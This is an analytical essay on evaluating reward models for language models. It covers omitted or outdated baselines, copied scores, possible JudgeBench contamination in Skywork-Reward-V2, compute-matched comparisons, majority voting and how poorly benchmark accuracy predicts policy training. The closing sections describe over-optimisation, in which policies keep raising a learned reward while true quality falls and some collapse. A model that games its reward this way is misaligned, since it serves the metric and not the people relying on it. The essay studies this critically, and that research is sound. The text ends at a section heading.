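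Training data can have a large effect on a reward model's scores. Liu and colleagues used one recipe to train a reward model on each of 39 public preference datasets, and the averages over seven benchmarks ranged from 44.8 to 69.4. Combining all the datasets gave 68.9, slightly less than the best one alone. Two successive releases from the same source, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, gave 63.6 and 68.2. A team that trained on the newer release and compared its model with one trained on the older release would have an advantage of about 4.6 points from the data alone.

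A paper about a training method can keep differences in training data from affecting the comparison by retraining the baseline methods on its own data, as the DeepSeek-GRM team did with some of theirs. A paper about a dataset should instead keep the method and backbone fixed and vary the data.

### RightDiff and its rivals from 2024

Retraining is expensive, so most results tables also include competing models as their developers released them, often with scores copied from earlier papers. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, November 2026) is one example. Its generative reward model lists the differences between two answers, selects the ones that matter, turns those into criteria, and evaluates both answers on each criterion before picking the better one. The version built on Qwen3 8B averages 81.1 over RewardBench and RM-Bench, which the paper describes as better than all open-source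 reward models and leading proprietary LLM judges.

These are the rivals in its main table:

| Kind | Models | Period | Best average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judges | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B | 2024 | 79.6 |
| Scalar reward models | SteerLM-RM 70B, Eurus-RM 7B, InternLM2 7B Reward, ArmoRM 8B | 2024 or earlier | 79.1 |
| Generative reward models | RM-R1, JudgeLRM, FARE and three rubric-based models | 2025 and 2026 | 78.3 |

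The generative rivals are reasonably recent, and most of them share RightDiff's backbone. The LLM judges are more than two years old. By November 2026, OpenAI had reached GPT-6.2 and Anthropic had reached Claude Fable 5.2, so a 1.5-point lead over GPT-4o is very little evidence of how RightDiff compares with the leading judges of that time. The researchers used Qwen3.5-397B to write RightDiff's training examples and Qwen3.7-Max to prepare the reference material for one of the tests, but the table includes neither of these newer models as a judge. Qwen3.5-397B would have been an especially useful comparison because it would show how much accuracy a developer loses by running the small model instead of its teacher.

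The gap among the scalar models is more serious. Chen, Huang and colleagues cite *Skywork-Reward-V2* but leave its models out of the comparison. Several of them have backbones from the same Qwen3 family:

| Model | Backbone | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RightDiff | Qwen3 8B | 86.1 | 76.1 | 81.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Qwen3 8B | 93.7 | 82.6 | 88.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Qwen3 1.7B | 90.3 | 78.7 | 84.5 |
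| RightDiff | Qwen3 4B | 84.8 | 74.1 | 79.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Qwen3 0.6B | 85.2 | 74.4 | 79.8 |

On these published scores, RightDiff is 7 points behind a scalar model with the same backbone, and also behind one with about a fifth of the parameters. The Skywork models had been public for 16 months, so no ordinary rule about concurrent work would excuse leaving them out. Doubts about Skywork's training data might excuse it, but the paper doesn't raise any, and they wouldn't apply to every competing model. QRM-Llama3.1-8B, a scalar model from 2024 by another developer, averages 83.0 in Skywork's results. The paper's claim to have surpassed all open-source reward models is wrong unless these scores are badly inflated.

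RightDiff's method may still be good, and a matched baseline in the paper supports it. With the same backbone and starting checkpoint, reinforcement learning that rewarded only the verdict averaged 78.6, no better than the 78.9 before reinforcement learning. Rewarding the differences as well raised the average to 81.1. This 2.5-point gain over the verdict-only reward is at least three times the standard error of a lead on these two benchmarks, even if RM-Bench's nine comparisons per prompt are perfectly correlated. As with the human critiques, part of the gain may come from the extra information in the reward, which relies on reference evidence and a larger model to check it.

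### What copying does to a score

Chen and colleagues do not say which scores in the main table they copied and which they measured. GPT-4o's average of 79.6 is identical to the one in Chen, Zhao and colleagues' paper on rewarding intermediate judgements, which lists the same three judges, so both papers probably took the scores from a common source. RightDiff's score is an average over both orders of each pair. A copied score may have been calculated differently, in which case the two may not be comparable.

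Two papers can report very different scores for what seems to be the same model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 61.0 on RM-Bench in RightDiff's table and 74.5 in Skywork's. RightDiff reports results for the June 2024 version, while Skywork's table doesn't name a version, so these may be different models. RightDiff's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 15.1 points using the first score and 1.6 using the second.

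A model's score can even differ within a paper. Liu and colleagues report a RewardBench score for GRM-gemma2-2B, another developer's reward model, of 88.5 in one table and 80.5 in another, without explaining the difference. Skywork's own model based on Gemma 2 2B scored 89.4, so better data and training seem to add either 0.9 or 8.9 points, depending on the table. Skywork's lead in the average over all seven benchmarks varies less, at 7.7 or 8.2 points.

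A reasonable defence of old scores is that they keep papers comparable. If every paper lists the same GPT-4o result, readers can compare a 2026 model with one from 2025 without running either. Companies also withdraw old models, and then a copied score may be the only one available.

These are good reasons to keep an old row in the table, but the Claude scores show that copied scores aren't always comparable. The version, prompt and scoring rule must be the same. Even if they are, a 2024 judge is not a substitute for the best judge of 2026.

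Authors could keep the old rows, mark them as copied, and add results from their own set-up for one current judge and the strongest reward model with the same backbone. RewardBench and RM-Bench together contain about 15,000 comparisons, or 30,000 judgements if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Most teams that can train an 8-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning have the budget for this.

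### Skywork-Reward-V2 and the missing instruction

A strong competing model with unknown training data creates the opposite problem, because the comparison may be unfair to the new model. Liu and colleagues collected 40 million comparisons from public sources. People checked a small part of the data, LLMs labelled more of it using the checked examples as a guide, and reward models then filtered the rest. Liu and colleagues trained the seven standard models on the remaining 26 million comparisons. They trained the flagship, which Skywork calls an experimental release, on those and on the discarded comparisons with their labels reversed. The flagship averages 88.6 over seven benchmarks, against 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which has almost nine times as many parameters.

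Zhilin Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, found these results suspiciously good. The flagship led on every benchmark, even though some of the benchmarks hardly correlate with each other. It also did about as well as o3-mini on the hard reasoning questions in JudgeBench, despite being a scalar model that does no reasoning in text. At the time, Skywork had not reported a downstream test in its paper or released the data.

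An earlier Skywork dataset, from 2024, overlapped with RewardBench, apparently by accident, and the company released a cleaned version after Nathan Lambert pointed this out. The overlap is weaker evidence than it sounds, because in Skywork's own results the Llama model trained on the cleaned data scored 93.1 on RewardBench, slightly higher than the 92.5 scored by the model trained on the original data.

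Without the data, Zhilin Wang looked for indirect signs of contamination. The 154 knowledge questions in JudgeBench are multiple-choice, and each prompt ends with an instruction to repeat the letter of the answer five times, as in "KKKKK". The instruction makes answers easier to extract but doesn't affect which one is right. Wang deleted it from the prompts and removed the five-letter strings from the responses, which still stated the chosen letter elsewhere. A reward model that judges the content should score about the same, while one that has learned the benchmark's format might do worse.

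| Skywork model | Original (%) | Instruction removed (%) | Drop (points) | Share of lead over chance lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2 Llama 3.1 8B, 40M (flagship) | 80.5 | 66.9 | 13.6 | 45% |
| V2 Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7 | 70.1 | 4.6 | 19% |
| V2 Qwen3 8B | 69.5 | 63.6 | 5.9 | 30% |
| 2024 Llama 3.1 8B, original data | 58.5 | 53.0 | 5.5 | 65% |
| 2024 Llama 3.1 8B, cleaned data | 59.7 | 53.9 | 5.8 | 60% |

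The flagship model lost more than twice as many points as any other model in its family and fell behind the standard V2 model with the same backbone. Zhilin Wang concludes that the flagship is substantially more overfitted to this part of JudgeBench, and that contamination is possible but not proven.

The sample is small. The flagship lost a net 21 questions, and the standard V2 Llama model lost a net 7. The standard error of the flagship's drop is 2.8 points if no verdict changed from wrong to right and 4.0 points if ten did, so the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 9-point difference between the two models' drops is less certain. If we treat the drops as independent, the difference is 2.8 standard errors if no verdicts improved for either model, but only 1.7 if ten improved for each. Wang didn't publish the item-level results needed to settle this.

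The flagship looks less unusual in the last column of the table, which is not in Wang's post. Guessing scores 50% on these pairs. The flagship started 30.5 points above that and the 2024 models started fewer than 10 points above it, but the 2024 models lost a larger share of their lead. It isn't obvious whether points or shares are the better measure. Points make more sense if the instruction affects a fixed set of questions, and shares make more sense if it weakens every judgement a little.

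Other innocent explanations are possible. The same instruction may occur in public preference data from some other source, so the flagship could have learned the format without seeing JudgeBench. It may also have learned to reward answers that follow formatting instructions, which is generally useful. Since all five models lost accuracy, the edit may make the pairs harder to judge. Wang tested no model from another developer, so we can't tell how large a drop is normal.

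Skywork's data-curation experiment is also some evidence against simple leakage. After eight rounds of collecting data, a model trained on the original labels averaged 72.2. Filtering by LLMs and a reward model without human guidance gave 74.2, and the human-guided process gave 79.0, or 83.0 with reversed labels included. If the public pool had contained many benchmark items with the right labels, the unfiltered data should have helped more than it did. But this experiment covers only the early stage of the process, and the flagship's extra data came later.

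### How averaging changed the winner

Zhilin Wang also noticed that Skywork had averaged its JudgeBench scores differently from the official leaderboard. JudgeBench has 154 questions on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. Skywork used a macro-average, which weights the four subjects equally, while the leaderboard uses a micro-average, which weights every question equally.

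| Model | Macro-average | Micro-average |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 86.2 | 80.9 |
| Skywork flagship | 83.4 | 81.7 |

o3-mini leads on the macro-average because it got all 42 coding questions right, and these count for a quarter of that average. The flagship leads on the micro-average, but only by three questions out of 350. So Skywork's mistake worked against its own model here. Still, anyone who copied the 83.4 into a table beside the official 80.9 would see a lead of 2.5 points instead of 0.8.

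If the flagship also gets 21 fewer knowledge questions right without the redundant instruction, its micro-average would fall by 6 points, to about 76. The two models would then switch order again, unless removing the instruction hurts o3-mini just as much.

### Skywork's later evidence, and the case against closed data

The later version of the Skywork paper does not cite Wang's test, but it addresses two of the concerns. Liu and colleagues originally removed any comparison that shared 13 consecutive words or word pieces with a benchmark prompt. They have since searched both prompts and responses for overlaps as short as five, and used a large Qwen3 model to filter out false matches. They report no real contamination. This is a serious check, but a close paraphrase can share very few exact phrases with the original, and outsiders can't repeat the search without the data.

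The later version also has downstream tests, in which policies trained with the standard V2 Llama model did better on average than those trained with Skywork's 2024 reward models. On an internal set of comparisons, the same V2 model agreed with people 81.2% of the time, against 74.3% for GPT-4o. These results make it hard to dismiss the V2 series as a product of contamination, but they do not include the flagship, the model that Wang's test put in doubt.

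For now, the standard V2 models seem reasonable baselines, and papers that build on Qwen3 should include the V2 model with the same backbone. The flagship is a riskier choice because a new model that loses to it on JudgeBench may be worse, or may just not have been trained on the format.

Zhilin Wang's broader complaint is that developers have an incentive to keep their training data private. Publishing the data lets others search it for benchmark questions. Developers who publish only the finished model face much less risk of discovery, and the leaderboard still puts them on top if their scores are higher. Wang compares this to George Akerlof's 1970 account of the used-car market, in which buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, so sellers of good cars can't get a fair price and leave the market. Developers of open reward models might likewise give up.

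*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) illustrates the problem such developers face. Reward models trained on this open dataset of more than 40,000 human-labelled comparisons reached 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, about 10 points above earlier reward models and among the best results at the time. Skywork's flagship soon reported 96.0% on RM-Bench, which made the open models look obsolete. Wang has a stake in this as the first author of *HelpSteer2-Preference*, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it.

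Companies can have legitimate reasons to keep data private, as Wang accepts, and a secret dataset isn't evidence of cheating. Wang suggests labelling each model on a leaderboard as open-source, open-weight or closed, and keeping the questions in some benchmarks secret. A warning flag for known contamination, which RewardBench already had, can backfire because it only catches developers who publish enough to be checked. Authors can use Wang's labels in their own tables without waiting for a leaderboard. Those who release their data would compare their model with the best open-data rival to support a claim about their method, and list closed-data models separately for readers who only want the highest score.

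## Giving each side the same compute

Two reward models can share a backbone and training data and still use very different amounts of compute per judgement. A scalar model reads each answer once, while a generative model may write a thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning, and repeat this 15 more times for a majority vote. If the generative model wins, the extra compute may explain its lead. But limiting it to the scalar model's compute would also be unfair, because it would have to judge without the reasoning it learned in training. The scalar model returns the same score every time, so it can't use extra compute for voting and would need more parameters instead.

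### Counting operations

A language model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. A judgement therefore takes roughly

operations = 2 × parameters × (tokens read + tokens written).

*Refining Over Resampling* (2026) gives methods for improving a model's answers the same compute, and counts the operations of any reward model toward the total.

Suppose a developer compares two answers, and the prompt plus either answer is 1,000 tokens long. A scalar model reads two inputs of 1,000 tokens, while a judge reads one input of about 2,000.

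| System | Tokens read | Tokens written | Operations | Scalar model = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B scalar model | 2,000 | 0 | 3.2 × 10¹³ | 1 |
| 8B judge, one vote | 2,000 | 1,000 | 4.8 × 10¹³ | 1.5 |
| 8B judge, 16 votes | 2,000 | 16,000 | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 9 |
| 70B judge, one-token verdict | 2,000 | 1 | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 9 |

The equal-compute baseline for the 16-vote judge is a 70-billion-parameter judge that gives its verdict immediately. A 70-billion-parameter scalar model would use about the same amount of compute. A paper that compares its 16-vote judge only with 8-billion-parameter scalar models can't show whether voting was a better use of the compute than a larger model.

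The table assumes that the judge reads the answers once and reuses that work for all 16 votes. If it reads them again for each vote, it uses 24 times as many operations as the scalar model. The rule also leaves out attention, the step that relates each token to the earlier ones, which accounts for a larger share of the operations as texts get longer.

### Waiting time and price

Two reward models can use the same number of operations but take very different amounts of time. A scalar model processes all the tokens of an answer together, which *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes as a single forward pass. A judge that generates text has to finish each token before it starts the next, and for much of that time the hardware is moving data instead of calculating.

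Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, measured both operations and running time. They generated 32 solutions to each problem from AIME, a mathematics competition, and checked them with either a 1.5-billion-parameter scalar model or Heimdall, a 32-billion-parameter model that writes out its checks. Checking every solution twice with Heimdall took about 150 times as many operations as scoring them with the scalar model and about 2,000 times as long (3,424 seconds against 1.66), so each of Heimdall's operations took roughly 14 times as long. Much of the gap in operations comes from Heimdall's size, so these figures don't isolate the effect of reasoning.

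*Judging in Latent Space* (2026) holds model size constant and compresses the reasoning of an 8-billion-parameter judge into fewer steps, which made nine votes 6.9 to 7.8 times faster. When the ordinary and compressed judges both had to generate exactly 50 steps, their running times differed by 1.7%.

Votes can run in parallel, so a few of them add little waiting time. On one GPU, Montgomery and colleagues' solver took 273 seconds for one solution and 288 for four, but 1,434 for 32.

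Price doesn't closely track operations or time. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) lists prices at which Llama 3.3 70B costs 5.6 times as much per input token as Qwen3-32B, although it has only about 2.2 times as many parameters. For both models, output tokens cost three to four times as much as input tokens, so written reasoning is more expensive than the operation count suggests. A paper should therefore report operations, time and hardware.

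### Who got votes in the DeepSeek-GRM tests

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeepSeek-GRM, a generative reward model built on Gemma 2 27B. The model writes principles suited to the question, critiques the answers using those principles, and gives each answer a score from 1 to 10. The researchers combine several judgements by adding up the scores. They also trained a "meta RM", a scalar model that rates the judgements, so that they can count only the better half.

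The backbones are well matched because Liu and colleagues retrained four rival methods on Gemma 2 27B, using all the compatible data. Two are scalar models: an ordinary Bradley–Terry model and PairRM, which scores a pair of answers together. The third, CLoud, writes a critique before it outputs a number. The fourth, which they call "LLM-as-a-Judge" even though they fine-tuned it, picks between two answers. The scores below are averages over RewardBench, RMB and two parts of PPE.

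| Model | One judgement, temperature 0 | One judgement, temperature 0.5 | 8 votes | 32 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM | 69.9 | 67.9 | 70.6 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM with meta RM | | | 72.0 | 72.8 |
| Fine-tuned pairwise judge | 67.8 | 67.0 | 67.6 | not run |
| CLoud | 68.7 | 68.5 | 68.8 | not run |
| PairRM | 69.0 | | | |
| Bradley–Terry model | 68.6 | | | |

Liu and colleagues report that voting over 32 judgements adds 3.1 points, but they compare it with a single judgement at temperature 0.5, where random variation lowers the score. A single judgement at temperature 0 scores 69.9, so a developer who would otherwise run the model once gains only 1.1 points from generating 32 times as much text. The meta RM adds another 1.8 points, but it is a second 27-billion-parameter model that has to read every judgement.

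Liu and colleagues gave the two baselines that generate text up to eight votes, which improved their scores only a little. They gave the scalar models no votes and did not retrain them on a larger backbone to compensate. Among their results, the baseline closest to DeepSeek-GRM in compute is Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a public scalar model that scored 70.5. With the text lengths used above, it needs 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per comparison, against 1.8 × 10¹⁵ for 32 votes from DeepSeek-GRM. At 32 votes without the meta RM, DeepSeek-GRM leads by half a point, though the two models also differ in backbone and data.

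The scalar baselines may be stronger than they appear. On RewardBench, the Bradley–Terry model's section scores average 87.1 and PairRM's average 81.7, but the main table gives these totals the other way round. Either the totals or the section scores seem to be swapped. If the section scores are right, the Bradley–Terry model averages 70.0 over all four benchmarks, slightly more than DeepSeek-GRM with a single judgement. On the part of PPE with checkable answers, it leads even the 32-vote version of DeepSeek-GRM by 66.7 to 60.4.

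Liu and colleagues also conclude that voting can outperform a larger model. On RewardBench, 32 votes from the 27-billion-parameter model scored 88.5, and one judgement from a 671-billion-parameter version scored 88.4. But for lack of resources, they trained the larger model without reinforcement learning and on only 50,000 examples, while the smaller one had over a million. The larger model also activates only about 37 billion parameters per token. With the same text lengths as before, its single judgement takes about an eighth of the operations of the 32 votes, though it needs far more memory.

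### One token or thousands

*RLBFF* compares its two main reward models, one fast and one slow, which are trained on the same data. Both assess whether an answer satisfies a stated principle, such as "accuracy of facts". The reward is log P(Yes) − log P(No), where P is the probability the model gives each word. The fast model computes this immediately, while the slow one reasons first.

| | One-token version | Reasoning version |
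|---|---|---|
| Backbone | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3-32B |
| Time per task | Under 0.1 seconds | Over 10 seconds |
| RM-Bench | 83.6 | 86.2 |
| JudgeBench | 76.3 | 81.4 |
| PrincipleBench | 91.6 | 83.8 |

Wang and colleagues built PrincipleBench, a set of 487 comparisons on qualities such as clarity and lack of repetition. The one-token version's lead on it is too large to be noise. They suspect that reasoning models give too much weight to correctness, which is mostly what the other two benchmarks test.

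The different backbones make it impossible to tell how much reasoning itself helped or hurt. They also make the gap in operations smaller than the gap in time. With 1,000-token inputs, the smaller model would use as many operations as the larger one after writing about 1,200 tokens per answer, but it takes at least 100 times as long as the larger model.

A better-matched comparison is between the one-token version and a Bradley–Terry model with the same backbone and nearly the same compute per judgement. The one-token version leads by 5.1 points on RM-Bench and 7.4 on JudgeBench. However, the researchers gave it a different principle for each section of the benchmarks. They used "ethical compliance" for JudgeBench's reasoning questions, which suggests they chose the principles after seeing the scores. With "accuracy of information" throughout, the leads fall to 3.4 and 2.0 points, so part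 of the original advantage came from unequal prompt tuning.

*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of different backbones by building both modes into one model. Its version of Qwen3 8B first gives a one-token verdict, A or B. If the model's probabilities suggest low confidence, it then reasons and gives a second verdict.

| Mode | Average over three benchmarks | Time per comparison |
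|---|---|---|
| Fast only | 77.6 | 0.12 seconds |
| Slow only | 84.2 | 27 seconds |
| Hybrid | 84.3 | 19 seconds |

The same weights produce all three rows, so reasoning clearly adds accuracy here. It adds 6.6 points but takes about 230 times as long. The hybrid keeps this gain with 22.5% fewer tokens, and in a separate timing test it took 27.1% less time than slow mode. Most of the saving comes from easier questions. The hybrid cut the time by 44% on RewardBench but by only 9.5% on JudgeBench, where it used the fast verdict in 8% of cases.

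Skywork-Reward-V2 on the same backbone scores 83.2 in a single pass, so the hybrid leads by only 1.1 points. This slightly understates the lead, because Skywork's JudgeBench score is a macro-average and Wu and colleagues' is a micro-average. With macro-averages for both, the lead is 2.1 points. A developer would still have to decide whether that lead justifies waiting 19 seconds instead of a fraction of a second.

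### Majority voting in best-of-N tests

Majority voting over answers, also known as self-consistency, is a baseline for best-of-N selection that needs no reward model. If the N answers end in a number or a letter, a program can count them and return the most common one. This is different from counting a judge's votes on which answer is better.

Suppose five solutions give the answers 42, 42, 42, 17 and 17, and a reward model scores them 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.3. Best-of-N returns 17 because one wrong solution got the top score. Majority voting returns 42, and so does a weighted vote, which adds up the scores for each answer (1.5 for 42 and 1.2 for 17).

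Montgomery and colleagues tested all three methods with 32 solutions per question and their small scalar model.

| Accuracy (%) | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 67.0 | 51.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| Highest-scoring solution | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| Majority vote | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Weighted vote | 85.6 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 65.0 |

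The third row shows that best-of-N is 4 points worse than counting answers on AIME 2024. Without that row, the reward model would seem to add 12 points. Using the reward model to weight the votes does help, by about 2 points, but even that gain is uncertain because each AIME has only 30 problems and 2 points is less than one problem. The paper's narrow intervals, about half a point either way, cover only the random choice of solutions.

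Majority voting is easy to forget as a baseline because it isn't a reward model. A paper's results table usually lists other reward models, and perhaps the accuracy of a random choice. Majority voting is a method from research on reasoning, and it has no benchmark accuracy because it can't pick the better of two answers. Yet it takes almost no extra compute, since best-of-N has already generated the solutions.

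A larger sample usually helps majority voting because, as *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026) explains, right answers tend to agree while wrong ones scatter. But it also makes best-of-N more vulnerable to a single overrated answer. In *Majority of the Bests*, Rakhsha, Madan and Zhang (2025) combine the two methods by running best-of-N on many random subsets of the answers and returning the most frequent winner. This beat ordinary best-of-N in 25 of 30 set-ups.

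Voting is a limited baseline because it can favor a wrong answer. If a model gives one wrong answer 50% of the time and the right one 40% of the time, adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), which tested two families of small models on 198 hard science problems, voting hurt on 57% of the problems for one family and 66% for the other. A good reward model can be most useful on such problems. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) recommends counting how many wrong majority answers a method corrects and how many right ones it spoils, because overall accuracy doesn't show these counts separately.

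Simple counting also fails when correct answers are worded differently, as they are in most ordinary conversation. *Efficient Best-Of-N with Radial Consensus Score* (2026) offers a version of consensus that accounts for similar meanings. For essays or advice, though, a reward-model paper could reasonably leave out the vote.

### Checking solutions at the same total cost

Majority voting is a much harder baseline for generative reward models to beat when the comparison counts the compute used for checking. In *When To Solve, When To Verify*, Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) criticise the common practice of giving both methods the same number of solutions. In their main experiment, Llama 3.1 8B generated solutions to 128 mathematics problems, and a fine-tuned copy checked each solution several times. With 32 checks per solution, the generative reward model matched majority voting with a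 quarter as many solutions.

The checks cost far more than the solutions they saved. If S is the number of solutions, V the number of checks per solution, and λ the length of a check relative to a solution, the total cost is proportional to

S × (1 + λV).

Here each check took twice as much compute as generating a solution (λ = 2), so one solution with 32 checks used as much as 65 unchecked solutions. Counting the compute for both solutions and checks, the generative model needed 8 times as much as majority voting to match it, and 128 times as much to gain 3.8%.

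| Solver and test | Extra compute for the best gain over voting | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 128 times | 3.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 512 times | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, mathematics | 64 times | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, science | 256 times | 2.5% |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 16 times | 2.5% |

Several of these gains are tiny in absolute terms. The science test had 64 questions, so 2.5% is fewer than two of them.

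The multiples make checking look worse than it is for a developer with a large budget. Majority voting stopped improving at about 128 solutions in the main experiment, so more voting would not have gained the last 3.8%. Checking also helped more on hard problems. On AIME 2024, it almost doubled the success rate of voting, at 256 times the compute. A checker fine-tuned for verification needed up to 16 times less compute than one without that training to reach the same accuracy. Singhi and colleagues show that a comparison at equal numbers of solutions hides most of the compute that generative reward models use, but they do not show that these models are useless.

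Scalar models have an advantage because their scores take so little compute. When Montgomery and colleagues compared methods at equal running time on AIME 2025, voting combined with scalar scores beat Heimdall at every budget below 22.5 minutes per problem. Heimdall could do better at larger budgets.

### Whether to count training and labels

All these comparisons leave out the compute used to build the reward model. In *RLBFF*, the one-token version took 24 node-hours to train and the reasoning version took 512, on nodes of eight H100 GPUs. DeepSeek-GRM took about 35 hours on 128 A100 GPUs. An untrained judge needs none of this compute, so ignoring it favours the trained model.

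The usual reason to ignore training is that it happens only once. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) makes this point about its own expensive training, in which generating and judging answers took 94% of a typical step. The argument is sound for a model that will make many judgements, and a developer can estimate how many it takes:

break-even number of judgements = extra training cost / saving per judgement.

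Suppose the alternative to training *RLBFF*'s one-token version is a prompted judge that occupies a node for 10 seconds per judgement. The compute saved would match the 24 node-hours of training after about 8,700 judgements, or 870,000 if the node can run 100 judgements at once. A long reinforcement learning run might reach the larger number, but a small evaluation project would not.

Labels can cost more than compute. The data behind *RLBFF* began with 40,821 pairs of answers, and human annotators wrote up to three paragraph-long comments on each answer, or as many as 245,000 comments in total. Node-hours don't include this work. The data are public, so other developers can use them for free, but someone who needs a reward model for a new language or a specialist field may have to pay for new labels.

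Labels can also substitute for compute when judging. The Fast-Slow model, trained on 20,000 comparisons, scores 77.6 without its slow mode and 84.2 with it. Skywork's model has the same backbone but trained on 26 million comparisons, and it reaches 83.2 in one pass. A developer choosing between the two finished models can ignore what went into training them and compare accuracy and speed. But a developer with 20,000 labels in a new field can't copy Skywork's approach, and should care more about the 6.6 points that reasoning adds for the Fast-Slow model.

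## Benchmark accuracy or results after training

More labels and longer reasoning can both raise a reward model's benchmark accuracy. But a developer training a policy needs a reward model that produces a good policy, and a baseline that scores lower on the benchmark may produce an equally good one.

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two judges with almost the same accuracy. Qwen3-14B, which had no reward-model training, scored 74.1 on HelpSteer3 and 87.9 on a pairwise version of RewardBench 2. RRM-32B, a trained generative reward model more than twice its size, scored 74.7 and 88.5. They then used each judge to train a Qwen3-8B policy in the same set-up. Rewards rose steadily in both runs, but on tests of science, coding, instruction following and general chat, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

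They also tested an untrained judge against trained versions of itself:

| Judge used to train the policy | RewardBench 2, pairwise | Policy's average over eight tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (the policy before training) | | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 82.7 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, rewarded for correct verdicts | 89.2 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, rewarded for correct verdicts with sound reasoning | 89.8 | 59.7 |

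Rewarding correct verdicts raised the judge's benchmark score by 6.5 points, but the policy trained with that judge scored half a point lower on average. That drop is too small to mean much, and it averages out larger differences between tests. The policy did 4.9 and 6.5 points better on two chat tests, but 6.5 points worse on AIME 2025. The last of the three versions did best, but it was also the only one trained on reference explanations by Gemini 3 Pro.

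### Why equally accurate reward models train different policies

Reinforcement learning makes an answer more likely when its reward is above average. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse a simplified policy that chooses from a fixed list of unrelated answers. The policy gives each answer y an internal score, and the scores determine the probabilities. During training, the internal score changes at the rate

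π(y) × [r(y) − V],

where π(y) is the probability of the answer, r(y) is its reward, and V is the policy's average reward.

Some errors hardly matter under this formula. If the policy almost never gives an answer, π(y) is close to zero, so a wrong reward for that answer has almost no effect. If an answer's reward is wrong but still below average, the answer becomes less likely, which is harmless unless it was the best answer. Benchmark accuracy counts these errors the same as a high reward for a common bad answer, which can ruin the policy.

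A less accurate reward model can even train the policy faster. Suppose the policy gives a mediocre answer 30% of the time, the best answer 1% of the time, and bad answers otherwise. The true rewards are 0.8, 1 and −1, so the average is −0.44. The policy's score for the mediocre answer grows at 0.3 × (0.8 + 0.44) = 0.37, while its score for the best answer grows at only 0.01 × (1 + 0.44) = 0.014. The policy moves towards the mediocre answer and can stay there for a long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the score for that answer falls slightly and only the best answer's score grows.

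Training also depends on the size of the gaps between rewards, which accuracy ignores. Halving every gap halves r(y) − V, which slows training unless the algorithm rescales the rewards. Shang and colleagues cite a finding by Razin and colleagues that training stalls when a reward model gives the policy's answers very similar rewards.

Finally, the policy changes during training, while the benchmark's answers stay fixed. A reward model may rank all of those answers correctly and still overrate a kind of answer that appears only once a policy is trained to maximise its rewards. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the usual result, over-optimisation, in which the learned reward keeps rising but true quality improves only for a while and then often falls. This is also how the trained judge's story-writing policy could peak above the untrained judge's and still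 finish slightly below it.

Shang and colleagues tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts training results. They trained four small policies with each of 13 reward models, three times per combination, and used another reward model, ArmoRM, as a stand-in for the true reward. The rank correlation between accuracy and the policy's improvement was below 0.4 for every policy, and sometimes negative. With only 13 reward models, each correlation is imprecise, but a strong relationship would probably have shown up.

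### Similar accuracy, different over-optimisation

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct, randomly flipping a different share of the training labels for each. To have a known true reward, they treated each model in turn as the true standard and the other nine as imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 pairings. For each pairing, they measured how much of the possible improvement a policy achieved when optimised for the substitute. If optimising for the standard raises the true reward by 2 points and optimising for the substitute raises it by 1.5, the policy achieved 75%.

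The rank correlation between a substitute's accuracy and this measure was 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.61 for proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Accuracy therefore helps predict results, but substitutes with similar accuracy still led to quite different ones.

Wen and colleagues also worked out what to expect if a reward model were simply the true reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. In that case, accuracy determines how much of any gain in measured reward is real. The relationship simplifies to

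real share = sin²(π × (accuracy − 0.5)),

where π is the usual constant. At 75% accuracy, half of the gain is real, and at 90% accuracy, about 90% is. Two equally accurate reward models would do equally well, and selecting answers with higher rewards would never lower the expected quality.

The experiments didn't fit this prediction. With one model as the standard, quality hardly declined as N grew, but with another it fell noticeably for nearly every substitute, including some about as accurate as those in the first case. The reward models' errors evidently weren't just independent noise. The experiment may understate the problem, because all ten models share a backbone and differ only in their training labels, while competing reward models usually differ in much more.

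### Human votes on nine trained policies

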